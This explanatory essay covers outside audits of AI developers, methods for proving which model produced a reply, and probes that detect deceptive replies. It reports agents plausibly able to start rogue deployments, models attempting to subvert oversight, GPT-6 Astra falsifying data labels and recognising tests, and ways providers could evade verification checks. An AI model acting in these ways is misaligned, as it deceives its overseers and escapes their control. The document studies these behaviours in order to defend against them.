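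METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start what METR calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. It found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it very hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months. All four companies let METR publish this uncomfortable finding, which is some evidence that the process works.

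METR acknowledged that any company could leave at any point before approving the release of its information, and that METR would not then reveal that the company had taken part. So a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left after seeing the results. METR also acknowledged that it noted redactions only where it thought they mattered a lot to its conclusions. It depends on good relations with the companies, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

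A silent exit does more harm when the developer can try again with another auditor. Suppose an audit has the same pass rates as the managers' test on old cases, 95% for a sound system and 20% for an unsound one. A pass would again raise the managers' confidence that the system is sound from 50% to about 83%. But if the developer can quietly drop an audit that is going badly, hire another auditor and publish only a pass, three independent tries give an unsound system a 49% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8³), while a sound system is nearly certain to get one. A published pass then raises the managers' confidence only to 67%. This happens even though every auditor is honest, because the managers never hear about the dropped audits, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

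### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access".

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can make redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. The top tier adds access close to an employee's. Six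 METR staff have this access, which includes company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems that Anthropic's own risk teams use. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but a bank does not choose its supervisor or decide which tier the supervisor belongs in.

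METR had already been working inside the company since 12 August on a different question, which was how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a year of one expert's time spent on one question about one company.

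METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the estimate relies largely on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and METR could not settle why. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

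In informal polls, Anthropic employees thought that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the auditors at METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up research "by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company added that the factor was plausibly above two overall. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It judged that the public report "overall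 understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" matters because companies' safety policies tie precautions to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody could have reached that second conclusion with much confidence from the public version of the Risk Report.

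METR had disagreed with the company before. In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and badly framed questions.

### The dispute over redaction

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the acceleration study, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. In one of the study's central findings, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, although it was not confident about this. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check the reasoning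 behind the finding that matters most for what happens next.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an account of exactly what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that METR is worried about. He called the decision a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice.

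Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had made a more general objection to this kind of arrangement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Accountants can check a company's books in private because the profession has agreed on what counts as a profit. There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims about it that an auditor could verify. While the methods are still in dispute, the experts debating them need to see the evidence.

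Both arguments have force, and they concern the same paragraphs, because a reader judging whether the speed-up will continue needs the same details as a rival trying to copy it. But McCandlish's argument is against publication. It isn't a reason to withhold the evidence from a second evaluator who signs the same confidentiality agreement, or from a government official who has no plans to build a model. If a second team saw the unredacted evidence and independently reached the same estimate, the public still couldn't check the work, but would no longer have to rely on a single organisation's judgement.

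It is also unclear how much METR's newer terms would help. They limit Anthropic to narrowly defined redactions, and NDTV reports that the company cannot veto findings on risks, incidents and practices. McCandlish says the acceleration study is separate from the embedded arrangement. The first report under the new terms will show whether the permitted redactions still hide the most useful evidence.

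### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the same promise as Amodei and had also spoken of "employee-like access". On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
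| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning; a second study, of monitoring, is planned | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such a study |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study models' internals during training to find and correct faults | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

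Goodfire's work may be valuable, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

Apollo's assignment is the most clearly defined. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for "subversion", which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as attempts by models to undermine the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. They will assess four claims:

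1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

The first three are claims that something is absent, and how much we can learn from a search that finds no subversion depends on the fourth. Finding none in months of internal records should reassure Apollo only if subversion would have left traces there. Apollo can test the fourth claim on models that researchers have set up to misbehave, though, as usual, the catch rate may not carry over to other models.

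Apollo may look at training data, code and intermediate versions of the models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information for security or technical reasons, or to protect its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold or redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

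Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitors were off for a week in August. Apollo can report this if the logs show a gap, but if the logs are missing, it needs OpenAI to formally attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

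The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer can be mistaken and auditors shouldn't publish gossip. But interviews are most useful for matters that left no record, and in those cases the rule lets the company decide what the public hears. Readers who see that OpenAI declined to attest to something will have to guess what it was.

Critics mostly objected to the narrow access. Von Arx complained in WXPR's report that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated has the final say over much of it. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

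OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily and with credible partners, but says it still does not meet Altman's promise. That seems fair, since the agreements go further than earlier outside tests but less far than the promise suggests.

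Even good access is of limited use if auditors have little time. After the break-in at Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had a total of six days on site at OpenAI. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers' judgement.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

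METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). It therefore still depends on something the companies can take away. METR has acknowledged that this was true of its spring report. In one case, researchers have measured the effect of this kind of dependence.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the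 measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% did. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

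The trial gives strong evidence that auditors bias their findings in favour of whoever hires them, even when they are measuring something as concrete as smoke. Interpreting an AI model's behaviour leaves much more room for bias. The trial does not show which reform caused the improvement, because the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the repeat measurements at the same time.

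The remedy would be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, but there are only a few leading AI developers and not many organisations able to audit them, so choosing auditors at random would change little. An engineer can check a chimney's emissions by taking a second reading, but no instrument measures a model's objectives. The regulator in Gujarat could also close plants, whereas an AI developer that gets a bad report from METR mostly faces bad press.

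Central payment and repeat checks carry over better. All developers could pay into a fund that supports the auditors, so that no single developer could cut off the money. A second team with the same access could repeat a random part of each assessment. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people to observe a waiting period before moving between an auditor and a company it has audited.

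### What the law requires

No law requires the engagements at Anthropic and OpenAI. The nearest thing to a legal requirement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the Accord. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit reported at the signing that Trump called it "morally binding".

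A company that ends a voluntary audit early therefore breaks no law. In a lawsuit, by contrast, a court can order a company to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Litigation may reveal evidence that no assessor was free to publish, but it is slow and usually begins after the harm has occurred.

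### An audit for the agency

If the supplier built version 4.2 on a model from one of these developers, it may give the managers METR's latest report. That report covers what AI agents do inside the developer's offices. However good it is, it doesn't show how often version 4.2 wrongly refuses a disabled claimant, or whether the supplier's own training encouraged those refusals.

The managers need an audit of the supplier for that, and as customers they can set the terms before they sign. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for high-stakes uses. The managers should choose the auditor and pay the fee from public money, so that the supplier cannot reward a favorable report. Half a year of an expert's time is a lot for one agency to pay for, but the forty others that bought the system could share the cost. A second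 team should repeat a randomly chosen tenth of the tests. The auditor should be free to publish a list of everything it asked for and did not get, and the supplier should have to disclose any earlier audit it abandoned.

The contract also needs an expiry clause. An audit can go out of date within days or weeks if the developer adjusts the model or the software around it, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. The managers can specify that the report on version 4.2 lapses as soon as the supplier changes the model. To enforce the clause, they will need a way to find out when the supplier has made a change.

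## Proving which model produced an answer

An audit of version 4.2 provides no evidence about another model that the supplier runs in its place. The managers cannot see which model handles an application, because the model runs on somebody else's computers and returns only the decision.

The obvious motive for a swap is to save money. A smaller model is cheaper to run, and so is a *quantised* copy of the same model, whose weights the provider has rounded to take up less memory. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) points out that a provider might also use a stronger model to inflate its results. An attacker might also tamper with the answers. If the supplier reaches its model through a routing service, which passes requests on to other companies' computers, the routing service could be making the swap without the supplier's knowledge.

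The draft contract requires a signed record with each decision, naming the model version that made the decision. But a digital signature shows only who signed a record and that nobody has altered it since. If the supplier's software writes "4.2" on every record and signs it, the agency still has only the supplier's word that version 4.2 made the decision. The record needs to be backed by evidence that another model could not have produced, and there are four main ways to get it.

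| Method | What it can show | What it costs | What the agency must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies with stored ones | The live model behaves differently from the audited one | A batch of test questions | That the provider cannot recognise the tests |
| Fingerprints of internal activity | The reply came from a computation very close to the audited model's | A quick rerun by someone who has the weights | That person, and that no cheaper computation gives the same fingerprint |
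| Secure hardware | A genuine chip loaded particular software and weights | Special chips and some loss of speed | The chip's maker and whoever can get at the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights matching a published fingerprint give this reply to this prompt | Roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, in one recent system | The cryptography, the checking program and the source of the published fingerprint |

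### Comparing replies

The agency can compare replies without the provider's help. While the auditor has access to the genuine model, it stores many replies to a set of test prompts. Later the agency sends the same prompts to the live system. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so even an unchanged model will not give exactly the same replies, and the comparison has to be statistical.

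Suppose version 4.2 recommends approval 90% of the time on one deliberately ambiguous application. If a substitute recommends it 80% of the time, 200 replies from each model are usually enough to detect the difference. If the substitute's rate is 89%, the agency needs about 15,000 replies from each for equally strong evidence. Comparing the full text of the replies uses more information than counting approvals, but a close substitute is still much harder to detect than a crude one.

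*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods against providers that try to avoid being caught. Methods that used only the text of replies had trouble detecting quantised copies and providers that substituted a cheaper model for only some requests. A provider that recognises the test prompts can also send just those to the genuine model. Log probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each word, gave stronger evidence, but many providers do not release them.

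A clear difference is therefore good evidence that something has changed, but a match does little to rule out a change. The check takes little effort, so it is still worth doing, especially if the test files look like ordinary applications.

### Fingerprints of a model's activity

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Two models that write the same sentence will usually have different activations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to check which model ran.

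The provider records a small fingerprint of the activations while the model generates a reply. A verifier with the same weights then runs the prompt and finished reply through the model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. This is much faster than generating the reply because the model can process all the words at once instead of producing them one by one. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or parts of words).

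The comparison has to tolerate small differences. Computers round fractions, and graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, so two runs of the same model on the same prompt can give slightly different activations. An ordinary *hash*, a short code calculated from a piece of data, would change completely even after a small difference. TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar codes for similar data. In the researchers' tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. According to MATS, a research training programme, a later method called Activation-DiFR needs only two tokens of output to detect rounding to 4 bits almost perfectly.

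These results cover only the substitutions that researchers tried, so someone may still be able to build a less demanding computation with a matching fingerprint. The verifier also needs the model's weights. Anyone can download them for an open model, but the supplier of a closed model would show them only to someone it trusts. If that person is the auditor, the agency is relying on the auditor again, though now for a fairly mechanical task.

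*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider commit to the whole trace of the computation. The verifier then asks to see a few randomly chosen parts. Producing this evidence takes milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof takes minutes. A single check may miss a substitution, but repeated queries make it increasingly likely that a provider that keeps cheating will be caught.

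### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes what it has loaded there and signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an *attestation*. The agency checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and the hash against the one in the audit report. The supplier could sign a false record itself, but it is not supposed to be able to make the chip sign a false hash.

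*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the audit itself. The developer's model and the auditor's test questions both go into the isolated area, so neither side has to show its secrets to the other. The chip attests to which model was run on which test, and users can later ask for an attestation that they are using the same model. The researchers built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the same kind of isolation as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

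The weakness is that the supplier, or a company it pays, has physical access to the machine, and researchers have repeatedly shown that someone with such access can defeat this kind of hardware. TEE.fail, an attack published by academics in October 2025, uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. In some cases the researchers extracted the keys used to sign attestations. A supplier with such a key could sign a statement that version 4.2 was running when it was not.

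According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, hardware attestation is available now, but the protection that Nvidia claims for its H100 chip does not extend to sophisticated physical attacks. A supplier that keeps the machines on its own premises would have the time and access to attempt one. The agency could require the machines to be kept in a data centre run by somebody else, under seals and cameras, but it would then be relying on the data centre's staff. That still seems worthwhile against a supplier who would swap a model to save money but would not break into a processor.

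### Proving the computation itself

A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need to trust the chip or its owner. It is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. The statement here has two parts:

there are weights W such that fingerprint(W) = C and model(W, prompt) = reply

C is a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the model's weights W that the provider publishes in advance. It does not reveal W, but the provider cannot feasibly find other weights that fit it. The agency knows C, the prompt and the reply, but not W.

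For years this was too slow to be of much use. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best zero-knowledge systems at thousands of times slower than simply running the model, and looked for cheaper methods instead. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which its researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It narrows the gap considerably, and works in four steps:

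1. **Commit.** The provider computes the fingerprint of the weights and publishes it.
2. **Answer.** The provider runs the model and sends the reply.
3. **Prove.** The provider reprocesses the prompt and reply and produces a proof that the committed model gives that reply.
4. **Verify.** The user runs a small program on the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects.

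The user's program does far less work than the provider's computer did. A simpler problem shows how this is possible. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes a billion multiplications by the usual method, but checking a claimed answer takes only three million. The checker picks a column of 1,000 random numbers and multiplies the claimed answer by it. The checker then multiplies the second table by the same column, and the first table by the result. The two final columns always match if the claimed answer is right, and almost never match if it is wrong anywhere, provided that the random numbers come from a large enough range.

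That trick would not hide the weights, and FlashProve's method is more elaborate. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it starts from an interactive oracle proof. In such a proof, the prover writes out a long encoded record of the computation, and the verifier checks a few randomly chosen places. The encoding spreads any error widely enough for a few places to reveal it. Hash functions then replace the exchange between prover and verifier. The prover first fixes the record by hashing it, and the hash determines which places the prover must open, so the prover cannot prepare only those places.

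Infobae lists four properties that a proof of this kind needs: the verifier accepts it if it is honest, nobody can forge it, it reveals nothing beyond what it certifies, and checking it takes little work compared with the original computation.

### What FlashProve achieved

The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta that anyone can download. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, so only part of it is active for any one token. FlashProve gains much of its speed from proving only the active part.

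| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token, weights rounded to 4 bits |
| Equipment for proving | One H100 graphics chip (GPU), 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of memory |
| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, good for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests, about 17 for a single request |
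| Size of one proof | About 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Cost of proving | Roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary processing |

At these speeds, proving a batch takes nearly four minutes, so the proof arrives well after the reply. A proof is also several thousand times larger than the text it covers. Neither the delay nor the size matters much to an agency that takes days to decide a claim.

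FlashProve's measured slowdown depends on the baseline. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the baseline as vLLM, a popular program for running language models, with Maverick in an 8-bit format on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* adds that the baseline is for processing a prompt. Writing text normally takes more GPU time per token than reading it, so the slowdown may well be less than 72 times for a service that writes long replies.

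Earlier systems were much slower than FlashProve, which needs about a minute to prove a single request of 1,000 tokens. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove that many tokens with the same model, according to the technical report as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). A company called Attestable (unconnected with *Attestable Audits*) claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model, but it has not published its code. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system's proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check, which is quicker than FlashProve's.

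### What FlashProve cannot yet do

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or roughly 750 English words, so a housing application with its supporting letters would rarely fit. It works only on mixture-of-experts models. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and someone who timed the proofs might learn something about the weights. The researchers left that risk for future work.

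A more awkward problem is that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding makes ordinary runs slightly unpredictable. The whole-number version gives identical results on every run. FlashProve also assumes deterministic decoding, in which the model always takes its highest-scoring token. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary processing matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position.

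The two versions may still behave similarly. If, for illustration, each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, fewer than 2% of 200-token replies would match throughout. But an honest supplier that served the ordinary version would fail nearly every exact check. To pass, it would have to serve the agency the whole-number version. The auditor would have to test that version too, since rounding could change decisions in borderline cases.

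FlashProve has a looser setting that accepts some departures from the model's first choice. According to Ticong, acceptance then depends on the chosen limits and does not establish how the text was produced. A cheaper model whose replies stayed within those limits would pass. The agency would need to know the limits and have evidence of how often a likely substitute passes.

A buyer would also need to know how much of each reply a proof covers. If a proof covered only the first token of a refusal letter, the supplier could have produced the rest by any means. The main benchmark checked one generated token per request, but checking every token made no measurable difference to the speed, so a buyer has little reason to accept less.

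Users also have to trust the checking software. The team wrote its mathematical proofs of FlashProve's security in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and built a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but the mathematical guarantee does not cover the C++ verifier. Help Net Security reports that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code are three separate versions of the system, and that the team does not promise they all match. Somebody has to check that the formal statements mean what the paper claims.

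The prover, the program that produces the proofs, has no formal guarantee. This should worry the supplier more than the agency, because a sound verifier will reject a false proof however it arose, but a faulty prover might leak the supplier's weights.

If the agency relies only on the supplier to say which commitment belongs to version 4.2, the supplier can give the commitment for a cheaper model and produce valid proofs for that model. The auditor should therefore demand proofs during its own tests and print the commitment in its report, so that the agency can check every later proof against it.

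Infobae describes FlashProve as a research prototype. Ticong notes that nobody is maintaining the code and that Anthropic has not announced plans to build it into its commercial services. The agency cannot buy this today, but it can work out what it would buy if the length limit were removed.

### Checking a sample of replies

The agency doesn't need a proof for every decision to catch a supplier that makes a habit of substitution. If the supplier uses another model for a fraction *p* of replies and the agency demands proofs for *n* of them chosen at random, then

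chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of replies are substituted, 60 random challenges have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954). If 1% are substituted, the agency needs about 300 challenges for the same chance. The number of challenges needed is roughly three divided by the fraction of replies substituted.

If proving a reply takes 72 times the ordinary GPU time, proving one reply in a thousand adds about 7% (72 ÷ 1,000) to the GPU bill. At 94 times, it adds about 9%. One computer can check sixty proofs, about 1.1 GB in total, in 17 minutes.

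The low rate delays detection. If the agency challenges one decision in a thousand, it reaches its sixtieth challenge after 60,000 decisions, and by then another model has made about 3,000 of them. If the agency makes 5,000 decisions a month and wants the same assurance every month, it has to challenge 60 of them, which adds about 86% to the GPU bill.

Sampling is also unlikely to catch a rare substitution. If somebody tampers with a single claimant's decision, checking one reply in a thousand has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The agency could let any claimant who appeals demand a proof for their own case, which would direct spending to the cases where a mistake does most harm.

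These calculations hold only if the supplier fixes its replies before it learns which ones the agency will challenge. If the agency marked one application in a thousand "proof required", the supplier could run version 4.2 on those and a cheaper model on the rest, and still pass every challenge. So the supplier should send each decision with a hash of the full prompt and reply, and only then should the agency randomly choose which decisions to challenge. The hash prevents the supplier from later substituting a different prompt for which the genuine model would have produced the same reply.

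Some fingerprint schemes are flawed because the verifier requests the fingerprint only after the provider has answered. The provider can then answer everyone with a cheaper model and run the genuine one only when someone requests a fingerprint. The contract should also count a missing proof as a failed one, because otherwise a provider could avoid failing a check by claiming that its proving software had crashed.

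### Claims about how a model was trained

The managers planned to test version 4.2 on 1,000 old applications that the supplier had never seen. No proof about version 4.2's replies can show whether the supplier trained it on those applications, so the managers need evidence about the training.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof of training data". The developer keeps a transcript of the training, which includes the data in the order it was used, the code, and copies of the weights saved along the way. A verifier repeats some of the stretches of training between consecutive copies and checks whether the resulting weights are close enough to the next saved copy. They needn't match exactly, because training also has rounding noise.

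A dishonest developer could invent part of the transcript. One check relies on the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen. If the transcript lists a batch of data just before a saved copy of the model, but that copy does not do unusually well on the batch, the developer probably did not use the data as claimed. The researchers found that their checks caught a wide range of attacks, including all known attacks on earlier schemes.

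This is better evidence that the supplier used certain data than that it used no other data. If the supplier included the old applications in only one of a thousand stretches of training, a verifier who repeated ten stretches at random would have a 1% chance of repeating that one. The verifier also has to see the data and pay for the repeated training. Zero-knowledge proofs at randomly chosen points of a training run could keep the data private, but work on this is at an early stage and starts with the simplest case, dense models, in which every part is active for every token.

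### Checking agreements between countries

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face the agency's problem on a larger scale, with opponents who have more skill and more reason to cheat. Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help check compliance with rules on the pace of development. A government could ask for proofs that a group of chips was answering users' requests, and so not training a new model at the time.

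Such proofs cover only the chips that a country admits to having. They cannot reveal a hidden data centre, just as an INF inspector at a declared site could not count missiles stored in a forest. Proposals for verifying such agreements therefore combine several methods. Security features built into the chips could report how the chips are used, and separate monitoring devices attached to the chips could check those reports. Programmes that protect whistleblowers could bring in evidence from people who know about unmonitored sites.

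If a country had to get past six independent layers, each with an even chance of catching a violation, it would escape detection less than 2% of the time. It would escape much more often if one stolen key or one bribed official could disable several layers at once. Many of the devices do not exist yet, and nobody has tried hard enough to defeat the others. Governments would also need limits on how they use such a system, because equipment that monitors every large computer could give whoever runs it a great deal of power.

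### Identity is not safety

A valid proof would show the managers that version 4.2 gave a particular reply to a particular prompt. It would be just as valid if version 4.2 had misread the payslip. It also would not cover the software around the model. If the supplier's program lost the second page of an application before passing it on, the proof would confirm only that the model had answered the incomplete prompt. Agency staff would have to compare the prompt in the proof with the claimant's file to notice the missing page.

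For now, the managers can ask for hardware attestation on machines in someone else's data centre, and run disguised test cases to catch crude changes to the model. If the attestation is sound, the model deciding claims is the version 4.2 that was audited, so the audit's findings apply to it. It also has any flaws the audit missed, such as a hidden objective, which would be part of the committed weights and so would not cause any proof to fail.

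## Looking inside the model for evidence

Researchers with access to the weights of version 4.2 can search them for a hidden objective instead of waiting for the system to act on it.

A recent test shows why evaluators might need to look inside a model. Apollo Research spent three days testing GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before OpenAI released it in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting, and 51% at a higher one, Astra's written reasoning contained statements that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

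A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test must be doing a different computation from one that would behave well anyway, so someone who could follow the computation could tell the two models apart.

Looking inside a model for evidence is difficult because nobody designed its computation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant. The developer sets the conditions, and the result is billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what those numbers do.

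### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a small program that reads a model's activations and estimates whether some property is present, such as whether a reply is deceptive. It multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The a's are the activations and the w's are the probe's own numbers. Researchers choose the w's by recording activations from replies they already know to be honest or deceptive, then finding the numbers that best separate the two groups. The finished probe takes very little computation to run, so a provider can apply it to every reply.

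In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such probes on realistic scenarios in which a model conceals something. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. As mentioned earlier, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies with a 1% false alarm rate.

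Even a probe this good would give the agency many false alarms. Suppose the system makes 5,000 decisions a month and ten of them are deceptive. The probe catches nine or ten of those but also flags about 50 honest decisions, so about five in six alarms are false. Caseworkers can reread sixty files in a month, so the probe would still be worth having, but an alarm would only be a reason to review the file.

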